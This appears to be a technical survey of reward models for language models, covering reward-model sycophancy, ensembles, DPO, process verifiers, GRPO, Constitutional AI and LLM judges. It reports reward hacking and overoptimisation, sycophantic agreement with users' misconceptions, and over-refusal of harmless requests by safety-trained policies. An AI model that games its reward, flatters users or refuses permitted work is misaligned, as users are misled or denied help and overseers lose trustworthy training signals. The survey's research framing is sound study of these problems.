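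"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested the reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually won, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. This was a demanding test, because the researchers had used a reward model to select each agreeing answer from 4,096 attempts. People also chose the truthful answer less reliably as the misconceptions got harder, so collecting more labels from non-experts might not solve the problem. Some forms of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning against the reward model, while using it to pick the best of n answers reduced others.

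More recent evidence suggests that labellers' preference for agreement is weaker than the 2023 results might imply. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured how much more often labellers preferred the more agreeable of two answers than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. It was often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The preference for agreement therefore depends heavily on the choice of labellers and instructions.

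Reward models still show a bias towards sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) used a set of prompts containing misconceptions. For each prompt, it compared 64 answers that agreed with the misconception with 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on a significant share of the prompts. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), all five reward models showed sycophancy, but the four newer ones showed much less than the older one.

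Smaller matters of style affect scores too. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) addresses five such biases, including biases towards extra paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold text. Ordinary accuracy tests can miss this kind of weakness because the reward model may still rank the answers correctly. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds typos, format changes and other disturbances to test pairs and measures how much the reward model's confidence in the preferred answer falls.

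### Repairs that kept the single number

One remedy is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five on the same data, changing only the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the output layer. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

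Suppose the five models score one answer 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, and another 3.0, 0.6, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.7. The second answer has the higher mean, 1.1 against 1.0, because one model rates it very highly. Taking the lowest score instead gives 0.9 for the first answer and 0.5 for the second. Subtracting half the variance from the mean gives about 1.00 and 0.65. Both cautious methods therefore choose the first answer.

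Coste and colleagues repeated Gao's experiment with open models and also tried flipping 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-n, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The two cautious methods showed no overoptimisation, but averaging the scores led to some when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the cautious methods reduced overoptimisation and needed only a small KL penalty to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which significantly reduced performance.

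Running five reward models takes more compute than running one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduced the compute needed by putting three output layers on one shared network, which worked about as well as three separate models. But an ensemble can only reveal errors where its members' scores differ. If the training labels lead every member to score long answers too highly, the scores will be similar but wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

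Another approach breaks quality into parts. HelpSteer2, a dataset that NVIDIA released in 2024, contains separate human ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The reward model predicts each rating, and training minimises the squared difference between its predictions and the human ratings, an objective that Liu and colleagues describe in their survey. A weighted sum then produces the reward:

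r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

Each s is a predicted rating and each w is its weight. If answers become too long, the developer can lower the weight for verbosity without collecting new labels. ArmoRM, another reward model from 2024, uses a small extra network to set the weights for each prompt, so safety can count for more when a request is dangerous.

Separate weights can also expose a bias in the labels. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a language model labelled answers according to Anthropic's written principles for Claude, which explicitly discourage sycophancy. A reward model fitted to those labels still gave sycophancy a positive weight. The researchers then fitted a version in which undesirable behaviours could not have positive weights, and penalising sycophancy made this version less sensitive to users' stated opinions. This works only for behaviours that someone has thought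 to include.

Developers also improved the data. The first Skywork-Reward models, from 2024, used only about 80,000 selected preference pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a collection of 40 million pairs, of which 26 million passed curation. People checked labels, and language models guided by their work extended the process to the full collection. The eight reward models trained on this data had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. The largest ranked first among open reward models on all seven benchmarks, which included tests of resistance to style biases and of best-of-n selection. A 1.7-billion-parameter version beat the best earlier 70-billion-parameter model on average. Scalar reward models were therefore still improving in 2025, although benchmark accuracy does not show how reliable they remain when another model is trained against them for a long time.

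### Direct Preference Optimization

In 2023, Rafael Rafailov and others at Stanford proposed training the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Their method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), starts from the usual goal of raising the reward r while paying a KL penalty with weight λ. The policy that achieves this best has a known form:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

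It takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives the identity behind DPO:

r(x, y) = λ log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + λ log Z(x)

The last term would be very hard to compute, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one answer's reward from the other's. DPO puts the policy being trained, π, in place of π* and minimises

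loss = −log σ(λ log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − λ log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))

Suppose λ is 0.1, the log-probability of the preferred answer has risen from −40 to −38, and that of the rejected answer has fallen from −50 to −53. The implied rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, a difference of 0.5, which gives the recorded choice a probability of 62% and a loss of 0.47. Training needs no reinforcement learning and no new answers from the policy, so it is much simpler and takes much less compute.

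DPO also suffers from overoptimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of λ and GPT-4 as the judge. As the policies moved further from the reference model, the quality of their summaries rose and then fell. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. With weak KL constraints, policies often performed best after training on only a quarter of the data. Correcting for length did not stop the decline. The accuracy with which a DPO policy's implied rewards ranked preference pairs only weakly predicted the quality of its summaries.

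### What a bare score leaves out

None of these repairs gives a reason for a score. Singhal and colleagues had to compare answers of similar length to discover how much of the reward came from length. Separate ratings help narrow down the cause of a score, but a correctness rating of 2 does not show which sentence is wrong. A developer who sees a surprising score or a labeller trying to correct the reward model therefore has little to check.

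Running a scalar reward model again on a difficult judgement doesn't help either, because it gives the same score. An ensemble uses more computation, but developers must train each extra member in advance.

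## Verifiers and rule-based rewards for checkable tasks

Reward models for mathematics developed alongside those for conversation, often at the same companies. A school maths problem has one right answer, so a program can label thousands of solutions as correct or incorrect without anyone's preferences. But the program needs an answer key, which exists only for problems somebody has already solved. For a new problem, a model has to estimate which solution is right.

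### Training a verifier on final answers

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI trained a model for this purpose and called it a verifier. They tested it on GSM8K, their new collection of 8,500 math word problems. Each problem takes two to eight steps, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve it. Language models did badly on these problems because one wrong step usually ruins a solution. The researchers extrapolated from models trained only to imitate written solutions and estimated that a model would need 10^16 parameters, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3, to solve 80% of the problems.

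Their method had three steps:

1. A policy learned to imitate the written solutions. It went through them only twice, because further passes made its own solutions too similar to one another.
2. The policy wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and a program labelled each one by its final answer.
3. The verifier learned to predict these labels.

For a new problem, the system used best-of-n selection, with the verifier choosing among 100 solutions.

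A verifier of this kind is a scalar reward model that learns from single labelled answers instead of preference pairs. If r is the predicted probability that a solution is correct, and y is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one, the usual loss is

loss = −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

A prediction of 0.9 gives a log loss of 0.105 if the solution is correct and 2.303 if it is not. Cobbe and colleagues used squared error instead and found that the choice made little difference. A verifier's score estimates the probability that the solution is correct, whereas only the differences between Bradley-Terry scores are meaningful.

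With a verifier, a 6-billion-parameter policy slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter policy that had only learned to imitate solutions. Verifiers didn't help when there was little training data. Those that made a prediction after every token worked better than those that made only one at the end, which overfitted.

Accuracy rose as the verifier chose among more solutions, up to about 400, and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that larger samples contained more solutions that fooled the verifier. Gao and colleagues measured this effect a year later. Cobbe and colleagues also found that a large policy with a small verifier did much better than a small policy with a large verifier. The verifier may therefore have relied on fairly crude signs of quality instead of checking the reasoning closely.

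The labels had a flaw too. Some solutions reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and the program marked these as correct.

### Scoring each step

A verifier trained on final answers is an outcome reward model. A process reward model learns from labels on individual steps, so it can show where a solution goes wrong. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind made the first thorough comparison of the two, using a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K.

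Annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. Every step before it counted as correct and every later step as incorrect. The researchers measured how often each system gave a wrong final answer, and how often its reasoning contained a mistake when the final answer was right. Each system chose among 96 solutions by taking the most common answer or using a reward model.

| How the policy was trained | How the system chose a solution | Wrong final answer | Faulty reasoning behind a right answer |
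|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewarding right answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Rewarding right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Rewarding high outcome-model scores | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |

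Training the policy by rewarding correct answers produced nearly as many correct answers as training it to imitate full human solutions, and required far less labelling, but the reasoning was worse. In one solution, the policy stated that "there are 2 days in a day" before correctly working out that somebody uses 12 face masks every two days.

The outcome and process reward models performed similarly. The outcome model's predictions agreed with the step labels more often (85%) than with the final-answer labels it was trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer oneself. This may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning rarely leads to a right answer. The reasoning figures are rough because they come from 200 problems per system, and the process model's 3.5% could be from 0.5% to 6.5%, depending on how one treats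 disagreements between annotators.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with GPT-4, far more labels and harder problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions. Labellers judged about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, stopping at the first mistake, and OpenAI released the labels as PRM800K. The researchers mostly showed labellers solutions that the current process model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the model had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions this way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing them at random.

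To compare whole solutions, they multiplied the probabilities that each step was correct. Three steps at 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90 give 0.85, while 0.99, 0.20 and 0.90 give 0.18, so one doubtful step gives the whole solution a low score. Multiplying also slightly penalises long solutions. Using the lowest step score as the solution's score worked almost as well.

The process model selected a correct solution for 78.2% of the 500 test problems when choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem. It beat both the outcome model and majority voting, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, the process model scored 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

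The two models had different training data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled test. They used the large process model in place of human labellers and trained small reward models on the same solutions. Step labels worked better than outcome labels at every amount of data. Outcome labels worked better when the large model assigned them, since it could reject right answers with bad reasoning. A small number of step labels performed about as well as a large number of outcome labels, which may explain why the DeepMind team had found so little difference between the two.

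Lightman and colleagues only used their reward models to choose among solutions, not to train a policy.

### Step labels from sampled continuations

Step labels require people who can follow the mathematics, and even trained labelers make mistakes. DeepSeek's researchers later cited an estimate that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K were wrong.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the labellers with sampling. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer. To measure it, a language model that they call a completer takes the solution up to that step and finishes it N times. A program then checks the N final answers. The soft label is the share that are right:

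soft label = (continuations that reach the right answer) / N

The hard label is 1 if at least one continuation is right and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a baker makes 3 trays of 12 rolls and sells 20, leaving 16. A solution's first step is "3 × 12 = 36", and seven of eight continuations from there reach 16, so the soft label is 0.875 and the hard label is 1. The second step, "36 − 20 = 26", is wrong, but one of eight continuations corrects it and reaches 16. The soft label drops to 0.125, while the hard label is still 1.

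More continuations therefore make the hard label more lenient. If each continuation has a 10% chance of recovering from a mistake, the mistaken step passes 34% of the time with four continuations and 57% with eight. Wang and colleagues compared the automatic labels with their own hand labels for 160 steps. Hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations and became less accurate as continuations were added, while soft labels kept improving. The team still trained on hard labels, which were simpler to use and produced equally good verifiers.

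DeepMind's outcome model had also learned to predict, after each step, whether the solution would end correctly, but its training used only the ending that the policy had written. Math-Shepherd samples eight endings for every step, which gives a better estimate but takes much more computation, because a ten-step solution needs 80 continuations.

Wang and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions in this way, and their process model consistently beat an outcome model. They also used it to train a 7-billion-parameter policy, with a reward after each step. This raised the policy's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% using rewards from an outcome model. For choosing among solutions to MATH problems, their automatic labels worked better than PRM800K, but Math-Shepherd had the advantage of four times as much data and solutions from models like those in the test.

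After the policy had improved through training with the process model, using that model to choose among the policy's solutions to MATH problems gave 41.1% accuracy, lower than the 42.3% from taking the most common answer. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues in which process reward models typically failed to generalise beyond GSM8K and MATH to harder problems, and did worse than language models prompted to criticise each step.

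Math-Shepherd also shares three authors with the later DeepSeek-GRM paper: Peiyi Wang, Runxin Xu and Yu Wu. Wang worked on Math-Shepherd as an intern at DeepSeek, where Xu and Wu already worked.

### Group Relative Policy Optimization

PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm at the time, trains a second network called a value model alongside the policy. At each token, the value model predicts the reward the finished answer will receive, and the optimiser compares the actual reward with this prediction. The value model is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory. It is also hard to train when the only reward comes at the end of the answer.

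In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek introduced GRPO, which replaces the value model's prediction with the average reward of a group of outputs for the same question:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for output i, Aᵢ is its advantage and std is the standard deviation.

Suppose the policy writes four solutions, of which three are right and earn 1, and one is wrong and earns −1. The mean reward is 0.5, so the rewards differ from it by 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −1.5. The squares of these differences average 0.75, which makes the standard deviation 0.866. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives the right solutions an advantage of 0.577 and the wrong one an advantage of −1.732. Every token in a solution receives that solution's advantage.

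With only two possible rewards, their actual values don't matter. If a share p of the group is right, the advantages are

right: √((1 − p) / p)  wrong: −√(p / (1 − p))

If only one of 16 solutions is right, it gets 3.87 and each of the 15 wrong ones gets −0.26, so rare successes have a large effect. If all the solutions are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group gives no signal about which solutions to prefer.

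For each token, the optimiser then maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A) − λ · D_KL

where ρ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote it. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which limits how much one batch can change the policy. With an advantage of 0.577 and ε at 0.2, the first term stops growing once the token has become 20% more likely. The last term is the KL penalty, which GRPO applies directly instead of subtracting it from the reward.

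DeepSeek used a learned reward model before it used a fixed check for right answers. In its main 2024 experiment, it trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO against a reward model built from the type of data used in Math-Shepherd. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. In tests on a smaller policy, scoring each step worked better than scoring only the outcome. With step scores, GRPO normalises the scores across all steps in the group, then sets each token's advantage to the sum of the normalised scores from that token's step onwards.

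Training made right answers more common but did not increase the share of problems that the policy could solve at least once in many attempts. *DeepSeekMath* concludes that training mostly brought out answers the policy could already produce.

### Rules in DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which DeepSeek first published in January of that year, describes two models that reason at length before they answer. For the first, R1-Zero, DeepSeek began with a 671-billion-parameter model that had learned only to predict text, and trained it with GRPO and two rule-based rewards of equal weight:

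- The accuracy reward checks the answer. For maths, the policy writes its final answer in a set format, such as inside a box, and a program compares it with the key. For code, the program runs the solution on test cases.
- The format reward checks that the policy has put its reasoning between the required tags.

Neither reward depends on the reasoning itself. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million solutions, and its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each question raised the final accuracy to 86.7%. The model's reasoning also grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although no reward specifically encouraged this.

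DeepSeek chose not to use learned reward models for these tasks, whether they scored outcomes or individual steps. Its researchers had observed that such models were vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining the models to keep up with the policy would also have taken a lot of computation and complicated the training.

Differences in training may explain why earlier results favored reward models. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind had done better with an outcome model's scores than by only checking the answer, and DeepSeek itself had done better with step scores. But the DeepMind team trained for only five rounds and kept the best one, while a policy that trains for thousands of steps has many more chances to find a reward model's mistakes. DeepSeek also restrained R1-Zero very little. It gave the KL penalty a weight of 0.001, compared with 0.04 in its 2024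 experiment, and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, but neither rule penalized either problem. For the second model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This slightly lowered performance, but people preferred the result.

Some of the people behind this work also contributed to DeepSeek-GRM. Junxiao Song proposed GRPO and introduced the rule-based rewards for maths, and Peiyi Wang and Runxin Xu refined GRPO. Wang and Daya Guo then showed that rewarding outcomes alone could produce long chains of reasoning.

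### Tasks without an answer key

Some tasks are only partly checkable. For example, a reasoning question may have a reference answer that a correct response words differently. When DeepSeek collected examples for R1 to imitate, it used an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge responses to such questions. V3 compared each response with the reference, wrote an analysis and ended with "correct" or "incorrect".

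Step-level scoring remains an active area of research partly because a mathematical proof has no final answer to compare, so every step matters. *LeanPRM* (October 2026) trains a verifier for proofs written in ordinary language, using step labels from Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. Lean replaces both PRM800K's human labellers and Math-Shepherd's sampled continuations, which need a known final answer.

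The trained verifier can still make mistakes that a policy could exploit. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that process reward models bring this weakness back in individual steps, after rule-based rewards had removed it from final answers. Its method checks each step with a program, based on the input and output types that the step declares. This works only where someone can specify those types in advance.

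For writing and other open-ended requests, DeepSeek went back to learned reward models. It trained R1's helpfulness reward model, which outputs a scalar score, on 66,000 preference pairs. DeepSeek-V3 labelled the pairs by judging each one four times, with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner. It also balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers. DeepSeek trained a separate safety model on 106,000 answers labelled safe or unsafe.

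DeepSeek used these models only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, because longer training against them could lead to reward hacking. That stage barely changed R1's maths scores but raised its scores on two tests of open-ended answers, from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 75.6 to 92.3 on Arena-Hard. The Arena-Hard gain may be partly circular, since DeepSeek-V3 labelled the preference pairs using Arena-Hard's prompt format.

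*DeepSeek-R1* cites writing as a task for which a reliable reward is hard to build, and describes large-scale reinforcement learning on such tasks as an open challenge. For these tasks, DeepSeek used human-written examples and a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, and hoped for a more robust reward model. The DeepSeek-GRM paper followed about three months after R1's release.

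## Written principles and language models as judges

DeepSeek had a language model label the preference pairs for R1's open-ended answers. That practice grew out of the ideas, from 2022 and 2023, that developers can state their criteria in ordinary language and that a language model can apply them. DeepSeek-GRM later built on both ideas.

### Sparrow's rules

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind wrote 23 rules for Sparrow, a 70-billion-parameter chatbot that could search the web. Typical rules prohibited making threatening statements and offering financial advice.

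The judgments still came from human labellers, who were each shown a rule, tried to talk the chatbot, Sparrow, into breaking it, and recorded whether it had. A reward model trained on these records took the rule's text and the conversation as input, so one model could handle all the rules. The probability it gave to the word "Yes" served as its estimate of how likely it was that Sparrow had broken the rule. In reinforcement learning, Sparrow's reward combined an ordinary preference score with the average of its rule scores.

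Glaese and colleagues compared their specific rules with a single general rule against harmful statements. Labellers agreed more often about the specific rules, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53 against 0.37 for the general rule (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Specific rules were also easier for models to learn. Given one conversation that broke a rule and one that didn't, the rule-based reward model ranked them correctly 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a general safety classifier trained on the same conversations.

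But when people probed for harm in general, at least 19 of 566 conversations contained a kind of harm that none of the specific rules covered. Training also made some social biases worse. On ambiguous questions from BBQ, a test of stereotyping, the average bias score rose from 0.05 to 0.10, where 0 means no overall lean and 1 means the model always gives the stereotyped answer. A rule against stereotypes applies to single statements, so it can miss a pattern that appears only across many answers.

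### Constitutional AI

Three months later, Anthropic's researchers had a language model judge harmfulness too. They called their list of principles a constitution. The method in *Constitutional AI* starts with a model trained only to be helpful, which often complies with harmful requests, and has four steps:

1. **Critique and revision.** The model answers a prompt designed to provoke bad behaviour, criticises its own answer under one of 16 principles, and rewrites it. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. Its critique calls this an invasion of privacy and possibly illegal, and its revision advises against it. The cycle runs four times per prompt, each time with a randomly chosen principle. Another model then learns to imitate the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.
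2. **AI-labelled comparisons.** The new model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model reads both, together with a principle drawn at random from a second set of 16. One principle asks which answer a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The feedback model's probabilities for the two answers become the label.
3. **Preference model.** A reward model learns from 182,831 of these comparisons and from 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.
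4. **Reinforcement learning.** The policy trains against this reward model, exactly as in RLHF.

The labels in the second step are probabilities, so the Bradley-Terry loss needs a small change. If the feedback model gives answer A a probability of p, the loss is

loss = −p log σ(r_A − r_B) − (1 − p) log σ(r_B − r_A)

The loss is lowest when the difference in scores, r_A − r_B, equals log(p / (1 − p)). A probability of 0.6 pushes the scores about 0.4 apart, and a probability of 0.99 pushes them about 4.6 apart. When the researchers had the feedback model reason step by step before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, and the policies learned to give more extreme answers. Limiting p to between 0.4 and 0.6 worked better.

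The result was still a scalar reward model. The principles and written reasoning influenced it only through the labels, so changing a principle meant making new labels and retraining the model. Policies could also still overoptimise it, and those trained for too long became harsh with users or told them "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most of the hostile prompts.

Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant more harmless than one trained on human labels for harm, and it almost never gave evasive answers. The comparison was somewhat biased towards the new method, because the researchers had told the workers to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one, while the older human labels were collected without that instruction and probably rewarded evasion.

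The 52-billion-parameter model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but its revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. Large models did almost as well when they revised their answers without writing a critique first.

### AI labels against human labels

Training on labels from a language model became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, by Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023), isolated the effect of the labels, which *Constitutional AI* had not done. The researchers took preference pairs that people had already labelled and had Google's PaLM 2 Large label them again. They then trained one reward model on each set of labels and one policy against each reward model. To reduce the effect of answer order, they had PaLM 2 judge every pair in both orders and averaged the results. People then judged the policies.

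| Result | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting policy's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting policy's | 64% | 63% |
| Replies rated harmless (starting policy: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

Only the difference in harmlessness was statistically significant. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

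The AI labels matched human labels on up to 78% of the summary pairs, 69% of the helpfulness pairs and 72% of the harmlessness pairs. The summary figure is inflated because the researchers kept only pairs on which the human labeller was confident. It also depended on using a large model, as the smallest version of PaLM 2 matched human labels on only 63% of the summary pairs. Agreement fell when the researchers had the AI labeller reason several times and averaged the results.

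Lee and colleagues also tried using the language model as the reward model, with no training at all. It rated each answer from 1 to 10, and the reward was the average rating weighted by the model's probabilities:

s = Σᵢ i · P(i), for i from 1 to 10

If the model gives a probability of 0.2 to a rating of 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.3 to 8, the score is 7.1. The researchers then rescaled the scores to between −1 and 1. People preferred summaries from the policy trained directly on these scores 60% of the time over summaries from a policy trained against a reward model, which had itself been trained on the same labeller's preferences. Lee and colleagues suggest this was because the reward model was only a copy of the labeller's preferences and went out of date as the policy changed.

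### Rule-Based Rewards

A principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves a language model to decide what counts as harm. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, made this criticism of *Constitutional AI* and proposed much narrower criteria. Their team at OpenAI broke a safety policy down into yes-or-no propositions, for example that a response contains a short apology, or that it uses judgmental language about the user's request. A language model estimates the probability that each proposition is true, and a weighted sum of these estimates goes straight into the reward:

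R_total = R_RM + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

R_RM is the score from a scalar reward model trained only on helpfulness. Most of the φ terms are the probability that a single proposition is true, and each w is the weight on its φ. To set the weights, the team generated answers of known quality, such as a perfect refusal and a judgmental one, and looked for weights that scored the better answer at least one point higher.

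Suppose the helpfulness model scores a plain refusal 0.6 and a judgmental refusal 1.0. The language model estimates the probability of judgmental language as 0.05 for the first and 0.9 for the second. With a weight of −1.5 on that proposition, the total scores are 0.525 and −0.35. The plain refusal now wins by 0.875, and fitting would make the weight slightly more negative to widen that margin to a full point.

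This fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. The researchers labelled only 518 answers by hand, to tune the prompts for the grading model. They then compared three policies without knowing which was which:

| Training for safety | Answers without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness only) | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human labels | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

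The policy trained on human labels was the safest, but it refused many harmless requests. An earlier version had refused every harmless request in the team's tests, because too few of its training comparisons ranked a helpful answer above a refusal. The team had to add refusals to the data by hand and retrain. Rule-Based Rewards avoid this problem because they penalise an unnecessary refusal as soon as the policy produces one.

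The method needs a capable grader. The largest model judged 94% of the propositions correctly and the smallest only 44%. The method also suits refusals better than tasks such as essay writing, where quality is hard to reduce to yes-or-no statements, as Mu and colleagues acknowledge.

### MT-Bench and LLM-as-a-judge

A general judge would have to compare answers to almost any request. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested whether existing chat models could do this from a prompt alone. They built MT-Bench from 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories including writing, maths and coding. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with A.

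Six models answered the questions. Language models then compared the answers, as did 58 people, mostly graduate students, who cast about 3,000 votes. Zheng and colleagues also had the language models judge the answers behind 3,000 of the first 30,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors ask whatever they like.

On the opening questions of MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with a human judge 85% of the time, and two human judges agreed with each other 81% of the time. These figures exclude ties, including every case in which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. With ties included, agreement fell to 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random choice. Agreement was about 70% when the two models being compared were nearly equal and almost 100% when one was far better.

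On the Arena votes, again excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with visitors 87% of the time, Anthropic's Claude 84% and GPT-3.5 83%. The two weaker judges look almost as good as GPT-4 partly because they gave fewer clear verdicts.

Zheng and colleagues then measured the judges' biases:

- **Position.** They had GPT-3.5 answer the same question twice and asked each judge to compare the results in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict 65% of the time, GPT-3.5 46% and Claude 24%, and most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first. This was a hard test, because the answers were very similar.
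- **Length.** They took 23 answers that contained lists and added a reworded copy of each list, with no new information. GPT-3.5 and Claude preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time.
- **Self-preference.** Compared with human judges, GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate and Claude gave its own a 25% higher one. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and some judges favoured other models too, so Zheng and colleagues drew no firm conclusion.

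GPT-4 was also a poor judge of maths. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 tests, sometimes on problems it could solve when asked separately.

Judging each pair of answers in both orders, and declaring a tie if the verdicts differ, stops position from deciding the winner. Showing GPT-4 three examples of good judgements raised its consistency from 65% to 77.5%, but made each judgement four times as expensive and may have introduced other biases. In the maths tests, asking GPT-4 to solve the problem before grading cut its failures from 14 to 6. Having it solve the problem separately, then giving it that solution as a reference, cut them to 3.

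### The same biases in 2026

These numbers are for models that are now long out of date. In October 2026, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff tested five current models as judges in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, alongside the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They added a misleading cue to each comparison and counted how many more verdicts changed than when they sent the same prompt again.

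Position bias had almost disappeared. Swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts for the 2026 judges, compared with 37 and 21 for the two older ones. Length bias had reversed, since GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding but all five newer judges penalized it, often enough to turn against the better answer when it was padded.

They reacted at least as strongly to emotional tone and invented citations as the older judges did. Some of these reactions may be reasonable, since rewriting an answer in an angry tone can also make it less clear, and a judge may be right to discount a made-up source.

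Lukassen and colleagues did not test self-preference, which remains hard to measure. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports that judges that handle both images and text tended to give their own answers higher scores. But a judge's own answer may be better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work that uses tasks with checkable answers to separate self-preference from real differences in quality, and other work in which judges favoured models from their own family.

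### Objections and replies

Written principles and prompted judges made labels cheap, let anyone read the criteria, and required no specially trained reward model. Critics have objections to all three.

A few people write the list. Anthropic's researchers admitted that they had chosen their principles "in a fairly ad hoc and iterative way", and thought that a wider group should revise them. A fixed list also misses cases, as Sparrow's did, and applies the same criteria to requests that may need different ones. (DeepSeek-GRM's answer was to have the judge write new principles for each request.)

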